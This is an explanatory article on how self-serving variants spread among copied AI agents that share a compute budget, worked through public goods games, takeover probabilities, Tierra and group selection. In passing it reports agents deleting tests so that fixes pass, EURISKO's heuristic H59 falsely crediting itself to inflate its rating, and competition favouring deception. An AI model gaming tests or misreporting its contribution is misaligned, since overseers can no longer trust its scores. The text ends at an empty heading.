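# Selection among copied AI agents that share resources

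## Copies, variants and the pool they share

Selection among copied AI agents occurs when some versions of an agent become more common because people or programs copy them more often than others. An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools and memory that let it work through a task in many steps. Copying an agent takes few resources, but a firm that runs many of them usually has to fit them into one budget of computing power. This matters to AI safety because the version that spreads may not be the one that does the most good. It may spread by taking more from the shared budget than it gives back, while the population as a whole does worse.

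Suppose a company runs twenty coding agents on a fixed compute budget. All twenty started from the same commercial model. They differ in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task, and the engineers have adjusted the weights of a few through further training. During the week the agents fix bugs from one queue. On Friday a script ranks them by how many of their fixes passed the tests. The engineers then start a second copy of each of the five best, usually with a small edit to the prompt, and shut down the five worst, which keeps the total at twenty.

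A *variant* is a version that differs from the others in something its copies inherit. An agent that only had an easy week is not a variant, because its copies don't inherit its luck. A *lineage* is all the agents descended by copying from one ancestor. After a few months, the company's twenty agents may belong to only two or three lineages. The *shared pool* consists of the compute budget and the bug queue. An agent that runs the full test suite forty times per fix leaves less compute for the other nineteen. The *copying rule* is the Friday procedure. An unwritten practice would also count as a copying rule, such as team leads cloning whichever agent a colleague had praised. *Retirement* is the removal of an agent from the set that the company runs and copies from.

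*Fitness* is the expected number of copies an agent leaves in the next round. It is an expected number because scores vary with luck. If a surviving agent counts as one copy of itself, each of the top five leaves two, each of the middle ten leaves one, and the bottom five leave none. A variant that lands in the top five in 40% of weeks, the middle ten in 50%, and the bottom five in 10% has a fitness of 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.3. Since the budget pays for exactly twenty agents, average fitness is always one, and a variant can rise above one only if another falls below it.

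Fitness in this sense does not measure quality. An agent that gets its fixes accepted by deleting inconvenient tests can have high fitness. Fitness and quality can also differ when no agent cheats. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), every agent runs the same unchanging model with its own system prompt and earns its score in contests against the current population. These scores rank the agents in each generation but cannot show progress, because when every agent improves, so do its opponents. The experimenters therefore measure progress against a panel of opponents fixed at the start. The population's average score against this panel can still rise without any new variants, because the weaker starting prompts disappear.

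### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, their differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin's 1978 restatement required that traits be inherited, rather than fitness, and the usual shorthand (variation, inheritance, unequal reproduction) is closer to that version.

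The company meets all three conditions. Edited prompts and retrained weights create variation. Copying provides inheritance, though merging and shared memory can make it more complicated than copying a file. The copying rule gives some variants more copies than others, and because they all share one budget, more copies of one variant leave less for the rest.

Selection does not require a limited compute budget. Lewontin pointed out that two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Likewise, if the company had unlimited compute and never shut anything down, a variant that it copied twice as often would still become a larger share of the total, but the others would keep running. With room for only twenty, one lineage's gain displaces another. Lewontin also specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the scheme covers cultural transmission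 as well as genes and can be applied to software.

Variation is the condition that software most easily fails to meet. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that copies its own weight file replicates without evolving, because the copy is perfect. To get variation, Hintze built small language models that reproduce from a text, the "genome". The text is both the program that trains the offspring and the data the offspring learns to repeat. Errors in the repetition are the mutations. In the first design, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the rest broke the program. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments that never execute. One harmless error changed "ever" to "evs.", and all 20 of that mutant's offspring carried it. In this work, only offspring that can reproduce count towards fitness. Likewise, a copy at the company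 that crashes on Monday morning adds nothing to its parent's fitness.

Philosophers have found problems with the three conditions, and two of these problems apply to AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes Samir Okasha's point that the conditions can hold even when winners don't pass on what made them win. Suppose the company's engineers replaced each winning agent with two copies whose prompts they had rewritten from scratch, and left the ten middling agents alone. The winners would leave more copies, and the middling agents would maintain some resemblance between parents and offspring across the population, but whatever made the winners win would be lost. Okasha's solution is to require a positive covariance between the number of offspring a parent leaves and the average character of those offspring. The second problem is timing. Two variants may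 leave equally many offspring, but if one reproduces twice as fast, it takes over. Counting copies per round, as above, solves this problem.

### Selection without a wish to be copied

None of these conditions requires an agent to want, plan or even notice anything. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that rules these out. Each population held twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in system prompt. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, built from products of five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500; in the other, each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost 1. The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero and replaced it with a new agent,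 whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. A model did the rewording, following an instruction that told it to vary the text and didn't mention profit.

The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned that there was a market. Over the 25 rounds, accuracy in the first market rose from 37% to 94%, and token use in the second fell from 309 to 160 per question.

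In a control condition without selection, the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and token use from 310 to 383. Over ten runs, neither change was distinguishable from chance, but they hint that the rewording favoured longer working. The rewording may therefore explain part of the climb to 94%, although accuracy in the first market still ended significantly above the control. The fall in token use is clearer evidence of selection, because any such bias would have pushed token use up.

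The family trees support the same conclusion. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. In the control, an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages survived. The comparison is fair because turnover was nearly equal in the two conditions, at about two agents a round. But about thirteen lineages vanished in the control without any selection, through the chance change that biologists call *drift*, so the company should not read much into the loss of lineages alone.

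### Where such populations exist

Prompt evolution is the simplest case. Tools such as PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt keep a set of prompts, score them on a task, and generate new ones from the best, without changing the underlying model. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes a line of research in which agents refine their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows in response to feedback.

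Self-modifying coding agents go further by rewriting their own *harness*, the software around the model that governs how it uses tools and feedback. The best-known example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of variants from which new ones can branch. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that ran for ten generations with two children in each. Each child first attempts ten tasks, then fifty more if it does well enough. Every child that reaches evaluation stays on record, but only those that meet set criteria can become parents. Retiring an agent makes it ineligible to be a parent but preserves its files. Keeping these variants can be useful. In one run of an earlier method, the variants together solved nine more of sixty tasks than the best single agent did, so a company that kept only the top scorer would have lost the ability to solve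 those nine.

Whole training runs can also form a population. In population-based training, developers train many networks side by side and overwrite the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. This differs from ordinary training, in which an algorithm adjusts one model's weights step by step. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats those adjustments as development, like the growth of a single organism, and uses "selection" only for the choice among finished models. One of its experiments gave each tiny model a heritable setting for how much of its training code contained brackets, then chose parents by how well the models told valid code from scrambled code. The average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89 in 25 generations. The paper also warns that its assumptions fit such laboratory populations better than the commercial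 market for language models, where the tasks keep changing and a model's success may depend on which models others are running.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe model lineages as already replicating through deployment, varying through training and competing for computational resources. They cite the roughly 10,000 concurrent agents that OpenAI ran in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the agents all ran on one internal model and solved the problem in about 88 hours. Researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, moved agents from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, and passed the most useful insights between groups.

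That is clearly a shared pool, but it is a weak example of selection. The agents had the same weights, and the researchers updated them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Only text differed between groups and spread among them. Lo and Zhao mention the 10,000 agents to make a different point, that instances with common weights and infrastructure can all fail at once.

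### Who decides what to copy

In the running example, a developer decides which agents to copy and can change the rule by editing a script. Similarly, in the archives of coding agents, the agents write the modifications, but researchers set the thresholds that determine which variants may produce further variants. So far, agents have gained much more power to write variants than to decide which ones are copied.

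Users can also determine which agents spread by what they buy and whom they imitate, without anyone writing a selection rule. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose a model and a general direction for an AI assistant. The assistants play social games in groups of 4 or 64, and users with poor results tend to imitate more successful peers. No single type takes over completely, and the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix.

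Agents may also do the selecting themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agent-directed evolution, in which an agent generates variants of itself, evaluates them, keeps the best and chooses how many to try. Some of what this requires already exists. Five of the nine flagship models that Hintze tested could write a working genome for a small self-replicating language model. But Hintze considers it still technically and economically out of reach for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring, and Lo and Zhao judge that humans retain considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and replicated.

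Real cases mix these. The company's script picks among its twenty agents, while its customers determine whether it can afford twenty next year. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators, who can ban a system. The report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists selection pressures among seven risk factors that can lead groups of agents to miscoordinate, fight or collude. It distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. For example, twenty agents could compete for one budget for years without changing if nobody copied any of them.

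Hammond and colleagues describe three ways in which selection might go wrong. Competition may favour dispositions such as aggression, deception and spite, especially where agents contest a limited resource, as Dan Hendrycks also argues. Models may pick up human habits from their training data, such as the belief that every negotiation is zero-sum. These habits can appear without copying, though copying could spread them. Agents that keep exploiting one another's weaknesses may also drive each other to develop capabilities that nobody asked for. The argument about competition relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution, and in February 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that replacing agents according to their performance after deployment "could become more relevant in future".

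One question they left open is whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. The company's Friday ranking is relative, so an agent can move up either by fixing more bugs or because the other nineteen fixed fewer.

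## How a self-serving variant spreads through one pool

Suppose each of the company's twenty agents can spend one unit of its weekly compute on something all twenty will use, such as an automated check that stops a fixed bug from coming back. Every agent that later works on that code saves some compute. An agent can instead skip the check and start on the next bug. Economists and biologists call this a *public goods game*. Each of N agents may contribute an amount c to a common pool, the total is multiplied by a factor r, and all N agents get equal shares whether or not they contributed.

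*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) gives the payoffs. With k contributors, an agent that contributes nothing receives krc/N, and a contributor receives krc/N − c. Each contribution adds rc to the pool, and the contributor gets back rc/N of it. If r is less than N, that is less than the c it put in, so contributing lowers an agent's own return whatever the others do. But if all N agents contribute, each gains (r − 1)c, which is positive when r exceeds 1. For any r between 1 and N, then, all the agents do better when all contribute than when none do, but each can raise its own return by not contributing.

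Let N be 20, c be 1 and r be 3, and let every agent earn 10 units from its ordinary work. If all twenty contribute, the pool grows from 20 to 60, and each agent gets back 3 for the 1 it contributed and ends with 12. If one agent stops contributing, the pool grows from 19 to 57 and each share is 2.85. The self-serving agent then ends with 12.85 and the nineteen contributors with 11.85 each.

| Contributors | Each contributor has | Each self-serving agent has | Average |
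|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | – | 12 |
| 19 | 11.85 | 12.85 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 9.15 | 10.15 | 10.1 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 10 |

The first agent to stop contributing to the pool gains 0.85 units. The other nineteen lose 0.15 each, or 2.85 in total, so the group is 2 units worse off. Every later switch lowers the group's total by another 2. Once all twenty have switched, each has 10 units instead of the 12 it would have had if the variant had never appeared.

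The calculation here replaces the Friday ranking with a simpler rule, under which an agent that earns 10% more gets 10% more copies. Because the company still has only twenty places, an agent's expected number of copies is its earnings divided by the average earnings. With one self-serving agent, that is 12.85/11.9, or 1.08, for the self-serving agent and just under 1 for each contributor. The average number of copies is one in every row of the table, while average earnings fall from 12 to 10. An engineer who looked only at which agents the script was copying would keep seeing successful agents and miss the fall in earnings.

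Average fitness, measured as earnings, can fall even as the fitter variant spreads. If each variant's fitness were fixed, the average would have to rise. Here, fitness depends on which other agents are in the pool, and each new self-serving agent lowers everyone's earnings by 0.15. Self-serving agents still earn exactly one unit more than contributors, but both groups earn less as the self-serving variant spreads.

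### The speed of a takeover

The standard description of this process is the *replicator equation*, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write as

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(πᵢ − ⟨π⟩).

Here xᵢ is variant i's share of the population, ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes, πᵢ is the variant's fitness and ⟨π⟩ is the population's average fitness. A variant's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. With two variants, the equation reduces to ẋ = x(1 − x) times the difference in their fitness, where x is the self-serving variant's share. In the pool above that difference is always 1, so the self-serving share never stops growing. It grows slowly while the variant is rare, fastest when the variant makes up half the population, and slowly again as it nears the whole population.

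The equation covers imitation as well as reproduction if individuals copy better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. It would therefore apply both to a script that starts new agents and to team leads who borrow each other's prompts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies it to three types of language-model agents, starting from equal shares, to project whether deceptive strategies would displace cooperative ones in the long run. Such a calculation shows how copying would change those shares under a given set of payoffs, but it can't show that anyone will copy agents in proportion to those payoffs.

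For copying in separate rounds there is a handier formula. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on genetics, derives it by counting. If one variant multiplies by W₁ each round and the other by W₂, the ratio of their numbers multiplies by R = W₁/W₂. That ratio is the variant's *odds*, its share p divided by the remaining share q. After t rounds,

p/q = (p₀/q₀) × Rᵗ,

where p₀ and q₀ are the starting shares. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters. If a budget cut halves the number of copies that every agent leaves, the factor of one half cancels and the takeover proceeds on the same schedule.

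If R = 1.1 and a variant starts as one agent in a thousand, it holds about 1% of the pool after 24 rounds, about 10.5% after 50, just over half after 73, and 93% after 100. Barton (2016) draws attention to the long early phase. The odds follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary chart the variant's share looks flat for a long time and then climbs quickly. Here it stays below 10% for the first 49 rounds, then goes from 10% to 90% in 46 more. Someone who worries about the variant only once it is common has lost half the available time.

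Variants can spread much faster in real populations. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a relative of HIV and treated with an antiviral drug from week 12. A resistant strain rose from undetectable levels to about 65% of the virus by week 16 and had replaced the original by week 20. The textbook puts the effective population at 150,000 and a viral generation at about a day. If the mutation arose once, at the start of treatment, the odds formula gives an R of about 1.56 per day.

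In the company's pool, R rises slightly as the pool declines, from 1.08 to 1.11, because the self-serving agent always earns one unit more than the contributors, who earn less and less. Leaving chance aside, the variant would need about 65 rounds to go from one place in twenty to nineteen. It would spread much faster under the original Friday ranking, which uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. If the script ranked agents by these earnings, with no luck involved, the variant would go from one place to 2, 4, 8, 13, 18 and 20 in six weeks.

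### How chance removes rare variants

The account above treats shares as continuous quantities, but a real variant begins as a single agent, which can disappear because of one bad week.

Traulsen and Hauert calculate the risk with the *Moran process*. At each step the copying rule picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and removes one at random to make room. Sooner or later one variant holds every place. For a variant with a constant advantage R that starts with one agent in a pool of N, their general formula simplifies to

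chance of takeover = (1 − 1/R) / (1 − 1/Rᴺ).

A variant with no advantage at all has a chance of 1/N, or 5% in a pool of twenty.

With the payoffs in the table, the general formula gives the lone self-serving agent a 10% chance of taking over the pool. It vanishes the other 90% of the time, even though selection favours it at every step. Its chance of taking over rises to 43% once it holds five places and 71% once it holds ten. If the engineers' edits keep producing similar variants, the chance that at least one has taken over is slightly better than even after seven separate appearances.

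Small pools are not safer, or only in a limited sense, because chance eliminates self-serving variants almost as often in large pools. In a pool of a thousand with R = 1.1, a single self-serving agent has about a 9% chance of taking over, almost the same as in the pool of twenty, because its risk of dying out comes from its own small number. A neutral variant's chance falls much further, from 5% in the pool of twenty to 0.1% in the pool of a thousand, so a takeover in the large pool is much stronger evidence that the variant had an advantage.

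Because the pool is small, contributors can occasionally recover. A lone contributor among nineteen self-serving agents has a 1.8% chance of taking over, even though selection favors the others. If new variants of both kinds appear rarely and equally often, the pool would spend about 85% of its time with only self-serving agents and most of the rest with only contributors.

These figures depend on how the copying works. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, set out in *fixation of new alleles*, gives the chance of takeover from the population size, the advantage and the starting share. For a single agent with a 10% advantage, the chance is about 18%, nearly twice the Moran figure. The formula suits populations that are replaced all at once, where luck matters less in each generation than when agents are replaced one at a time.

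### When there is no conflict

If r is less than 1, contributions destroy value. Twenty units put in would come back as fewer than twenty, so a variant that stopped contributing would raise the pool's total as it spread. The variant that spreads also benefits the pool if contributors privately recover more than they put in. Suppose the agent that writes a check usually gets the next bug in the same code, and so saves two units of its own compute. Contributors would then be one unit ahead of the rest of the pool, and selection would favour them.

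The case where r exceeds N is less straightforward. Each agent gets back more from its own contribution than it put in, so an agent trying to maximise its own earnings would contribute. Contributors would also spread in a large population that forms groups of n at random. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) gives the net loss from contributing in that setting as c(1 − r/n), which becomes a gain once r exceeds n.

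In a single pool, a variant that withholds its contribution can spread even when withholding lowers its own payoff. Let r be 25 in the pool of twenty. If everyone contributes, each agent has 34. If one agent stops contributing, it falls to 33.75, but the other nineteen fall to 32.75, so it leaves more copies than any of them. Hauert and McAvoy show that the gap within a group is always c, for any r. They call withholding spite when r exceeds the pool size, because the agent accepts a loss to impose larger losses on others. A copying rule that compares agents only within their own pool favours any behaviour that puts an agent ahead of the rest, even if it lowers that agent's payoff. Splitting the population into several pools can change this.

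A constant r is itself a simplification. Hauert and McAvoy think such linear public goods are probably the exception in nature, citing a review that found none outside artificial laboratory games, so they let r change with the number of contributors. Suppose that in the pool of twenty, r rises steadily from 3 for a lone contributor to 12 when all contribute, because the checks work better together. Contributing then raises an agent's own earnings only if at least eighteen of the other nineteen already contribute, so full contribution and no contribution are both stable among agents that choose by their own earnings. Now suppose r instead falls steadily from 30 to 10, because the first checks catch the worst bugs. Contributing then raises an agent's own earnings only when four or fewer of the others contribute, and the pool settles into a mixture of contributors and non-contributors.

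The second pattern seems more likely for checks on a codebase, where the fortieth test of a module rarely finds as much as the first. It suggests that self-serving variants will often spread without taking over completely. But this holds for agents that choose by their own earnings, or for large populations that keep forming new groups. Under either pattern, a contributor inside one fixed pool still has one unit less than its neighbours.

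### Free-riding, overuse and harm

At least three kinds of agent gain at the expense of a group, and they do different amounts of damage. People tend to call all of them cheats or parasites.

The example so far has been *free-riding*, in which an agent withholds its contribution and uses what others provide. The damage is limited, because every agent still has the 10 units from its ordinary work even when nobody contributes.

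*Overuse* means taking too much from a stock that everyone needs, as does the agent that runs the full test suite forty times per fix. Suppose the extra runs earn it 1 unit and take 3 from the pool, a loss spread over all twenty agents. Its own share of that loss is 0.15, so it gains 0.85 and the group loses 2, as with free-riding. The end point is different, because if all twenty agents do it, each has 10 + 1 − 3 = 8, which is worse than having no common project. If the stock takes time to recover, one week's overuse also reduces what is available the next week, whereas a free-rider in the checks example has no such effect on the compute budget.

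*Active harm* means lowering rivals' earnings directly, for instance by breaking another agent's working files. It earns the attacker nothing and helps only by lowering the average to which the copying rule compares the attacker. In an otherwise equal pool of N agents, an attack that lowers rivals' earnings by D units in total raises the attacker's expected copies only if it lowers the attacker's own earnings by less than D/(N − 1). For an attack that does 2 units of damage, that limit is about 0.105 units with twenty agents and about 0.002 with a thousand, because in a large pool nearly all the benefit goes to bystanders that the attacker left alone. Active harm is therefore mainly a problem in small pools, or when an attack can hit many rivals at once with almost no loss to the attacker. Free-riding has no such limit, and for a fixed r it becomes slightly more attractive in a larger pool,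 because an agent gets back a smaller share of its own payment.

### EURISKO and Tierra

Two early programs produced self-serving variants that their makers had not planned. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by Lenat, describes a program of the same name that invented rules of thumb, or heuristics, and tried them out in fields such as set theory and chip design. Every heuristic had a rating of up to 1,000, called Worth. Other things being equal, the program ran heuristics with higher Worth first, and it tried to make more general versions of those it had often used successfully. It therefore had something like a copying rule, and the pool that the heuristics shared was the program's running time.

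One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited at first and could not see what made it so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing to the discovery. This credit gave it priority for running time.

Stopping it was hard, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, and any safeguard would have been part of that code. The group finally put a small layer of code out of the heuristics' reach. Lenat also read through the results after every twelve hours or so of running and removed heuristics he thought invalid. The paper documents H59's runaway rating but does not count its descendants, so it is better evidence of how a variant can inflate its own rating than of how one spreads. Another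 new heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It was among the first that EURISKO eliminated, and the eliminations then stopped.

Tierra provides the evidence of spread that EURISKO lacks. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) set up a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions and loaded it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Random errors changed the copies. The programs shared a pool of processor time and memory. Each received slices of processor time in turn, and when memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, mostly the older ones and those that made errors. Nobody scored the programs, so their fitness depended on copying themselves before the reaper deleted them.

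Parasites usually appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traces one to a single altered bit. The change turned the marker at the start of the copying code into the marker for the end of the program, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying code out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could find and run a neighbour's copying code, because Tierra protected programs only against being overwritten. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, says it reproduced almost twice as fast as its hosts because it had only about half as much to copy.

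A parasite was a free-rider that ran its host's copying code on its own processor time and left that code intact. The host was harmed only because it now had a faster competitor for time and memory. However, Ray's closest study of parasites used settings that favoured small programs, so part of the parasites' success came from the rules of the simulation.

The first limit on Tierra's parasites was their own success, because they needed hosts to reproduce. A parasite could search only a few hundred instructions away for copying code. When hosts became rare, most searches failed, the failures counted as errors, and the reaper removed the parasites sooner. The hosts then recovered and the cycle began again. The public goods model has no such limit, because a self-serving agent there is ahead of contributors even when only one contributor is left.

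Some hosts also became immune. According to an archived page from Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of electronic art, these hosts did not retain the record of their own size and location, so a parasite that ran their code lost its own record too. An immune host therefore had to measure itself again before every copy, which used processor time. In one set of Ray's tests, fourteen related parasites failed against an immune host and a fifteenth succeeded.

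The most effective defence was to exploit the parasites. Programs that Ray calls hyper-parasites let a parasite enter their copying code and then never returned control. They replaced the parasite's record of its size and location with their own, so the parasite's processor began making copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. After that, the communities were made up of closely related programs, some of which shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours. Then a new self-serving variant, 27 instructions long, exploited this cooperation by placing itself between two such neighbours and capturing control as it passed from one to the other.

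It is hard to say whether the parasites made Tierra worse off, since its programs produced nothing except copies. They helped by one measure, the number of host sizes that survived. Ray started a community with hosts of twenty different sizes, and after 30 million instructions only eight sizes were left. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, sixteen remained, counting the parasite. This is only one comparison, but parasites could plausibly have this effect by holding back whichever host is becoming dominant.

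Tierra also shows a limit of the replicator equation, which assumes that agents interact, collect their payoffs, and then leave copies. A Tierran parasite reproduces by using its neighbour's code, so interaction and reproduction are the same step. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) explores this overlap using programs whose social behaviour and means of replication evolve together. It examines whether cooperation can last among programs that meet at random and remember nothing, conditions under which cooperation is very hard to sustain in standard models.

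## How competition between groups changes the result

In a single pool, a self-serving agent always ends one unit ahead of the contributors around it, so contributors' share of the agents falls every round. Their overall share can rise if the company divides its agents into teams, gives each team its own pool, and lets productive teams grow while unproductive ones shrink. Contributors' share still falls inside every mixed team, but teams with many contributors produce more and so leave more copies, which can outweigh that decline.

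In this example, two teams have ten agents each. Team A has eight contributors and team B has two. Contributions work as before, with c = 1 and r = 3, except that only the ten members of a team share its pool. Each agent now earns 1 unit from its ordinary work instead of 10, to keep the numbers small, and gets one copy for every unit it ends up with.

| | Team A | Team B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
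| Contributors at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Copies per contributor | 2.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Copies per self-serving agent | 3.4 | 1.6 | – |
| All copies | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Copies of contributors | 19.2 | 1.2 | 20.4 |
| Contributors' share afterwards | 73.8% | 8.6% | 51% |

The share of contributors falls from 80% to 73.8% in team A and from 20% to 8.6% in team B, but rises from 50% to 51% across the two teams combined. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because team A, where contributors are common, supplies 26 of the 40 copies. If the budget still allows only twenty agents, halving the number of copies from each team leaves 13 in team A and 7 in team B, and the percentages stay the same.

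### The Price equation

George Price found a general way to do this bookkeeping while he was reworking the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of altruism. The average value of a trait in a population can change for two reasons: some individuals leave more copies than others, and copies can differ from their parents. In symbols,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, z̄ is the population average, and Δ means the change over one round. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's fitness divided by the average, so w averages one. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average product of each individual's difference from average fitness and its difference from the average trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is the average difference in the trait between parent and copy, weighted by the number of copies each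 parent leaves.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the equation in a few lines. If variant i has share qᵢ before the round, it has share wᵢqᵢ afterwards. The change in the average is therefore

Σ wᵢqᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.

Since w averages one, the first sum on the right is the covariance. The second is the transmission term. Frank also fits gradient descent and other training algorithms into the same form. He stresses that the equation only describes change, with no assumption about its cause. It therefore holds for any population but predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses.

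### Selection within and between groups

The equation also works when the "individuals" are whole teams. The trait is then a team's share of contributors, and w is the team's average number of copies per agent, divided by the average across all agents. The covariance measures selection between groups. The last term measures how the mix inside each team changes during copying. If copying is faithful, that change comes from selection within groups.

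Team A leaves 2.6 copies per agent and team B leaves 1.4. The average is 2, so their relative fitnesses are 1.3 and 0.7. The share of contributors is 0.3 above the average of 0.5 in team A and 0.3 below it in team B.

Between groups: (0.3 × 0.3 + (−0.3) × (−0.3)) / 2 = +0.09

Within groups: (1.3 × (−0.0615) + 0.7 × (−0.1143)) / 2 = −0.08

The sum is +0.01, the one percentage point that contributors gained.

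The company could remove either term by changing its copying rule. If it copied all members of a team equally, according to the team's total, the within-group term would be zero and contributors would rise to 59%. If it instead scored agents one by one but always kept ten places for each team, team A could not grow however much it produced, so the between-group term would be zero. The within-group term would become slightly more negative, at −0.088, because team B's larger loss would count as much as team A's, and contributors would fall to 41.2%. Dividing agents into teams therefore helps contributors only if the budget can move between teams. The biologists D. S. Wilson and P. D. Taylor found the same problem in models of populations whose offspring stay close to home. Relatives in these models help each other but also compete for the same places, and the two effects cancel.

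### When contributors gain

For this game there is a simple general condition. Let p be the share of contributors in a team. A self-serving member has 1 + rcp units, a contributor has c less than that, and the team average is 1 + (r − 1)cp. Write V_B for the variance of p between teams and V_W for the average variance inside teams, and let V be their sum. Leaving out the division by average fitness, which cannot change the sign, the between-group term is (r − 1)cV_B and the within-group term is −cV_W. Together they make

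(r − 1)cV_B − cV_W = c(rV_B − V).

This is positive when rF > 1, where F = V_B/V is the share of the total variance that lies between teams. In the example, V_B is 0.09 and V_W is 0.16, so F is 0.36 and rF is 1.08, which barely meets the condition.

A little mixing is enough to reverse the outcome. If one team consists only of contributors and the other only of self-serving agents, F is 1 and contributors go from 50% to 75% in one round. If the teams first exchange one agent each, contributors reach only 61.5%. With two exchanges they reach 51%, as in the example, and with three they fall to 43.5%.

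The condition also covers the cases in the previous section. One undivided pool has no variance between groups, so F is zero and contributors lose at any value of r. In a large population that forms groups of n at random, chance alone makes F equal to 1/n, and contributors gain only when r exceeds n.

F also changes as selection proceeds. Suppose the company leaves the two teams alone after the first round and keeps the same rule. Contributors reach 53% after the second round, then drop to 50.6% in the third and keep falling. By then team A holds most of the places, and self-serving agents are spreading inside it. Contributors last only if something keeps making teams different from each other, such as founding each new team from a single agent.

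### Hamilton's rule and assortment

Hamilton described the same kind of problem in 1964 without dividing the population into groups. By his rule, altruistic behaviour spreads when

relatedness × b > c,

where c is the fitness that the altruist loses and b is the fitness that others gain. (Biologists write relatedness as r, which here already stands for the multiplier of the pool.) Relatedness in this sense is a statistical measure of how much more likely the recipients are to carry the altruist's trait than chance would make them. In other words, it measures assortment.

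In the two teams, 64% of an average contributor's teammates are contributors, compared with 36% of a self-serving agent's, so assortment is 0.29. A contributor gives 1 unit and gets 0.3 back, for a net loss of 0.7, while its nine teammates gain 2.7 in total. The rule is satisfied because 0.29 × 2.7 is 0.78, which exceeds the net loss by 0.08, the same amount by which rF exceeds 1.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 inherited connection weights steered each robot and decided whether it kept the reward for an item or split it among the other seven. The experimenters set c and b exactly by changing the value of kept and shared items, and they set relatedness by cloning. Eight identical robots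 gave a relatedness of 1, seven clones and one stranger gave 0.75, and groups drawn at random gave 0. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and ran twenty populations of 200 groups for 500 generations under each combination.

Altruism evolved whenever relatedness exceeded c/b. When the two were equal, the share of items that robots gave away stayed near its starting value of one half and differed widely between populations, as expected from drift. The robots couldn't recognise kin or remember past encounters, and selection acted on each robot's own score rather than on whole groups. The agreement with Hamilton's rule is impressive because many mutations had large effects or changed several behaviours at once, and the usual derivations of the rule assume that neither happens. However, the test was easy in one respect, because the value of sharing never depended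 on how many others shared.

Assortment can arise without common ancestry. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025), robots in a swarm can give up some of their own chances of survival to help robots with which they share information. Relatedness also does not guarantee cooperation when cooperating is hard to learn. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016) simulated robots that gained from cooperating only if they coordinated a fairly complex behaviour. Cooperation evolved in 20% of runs with related partners and 3% of runs with unrelated ones.

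### Teams copied from one checkpoint

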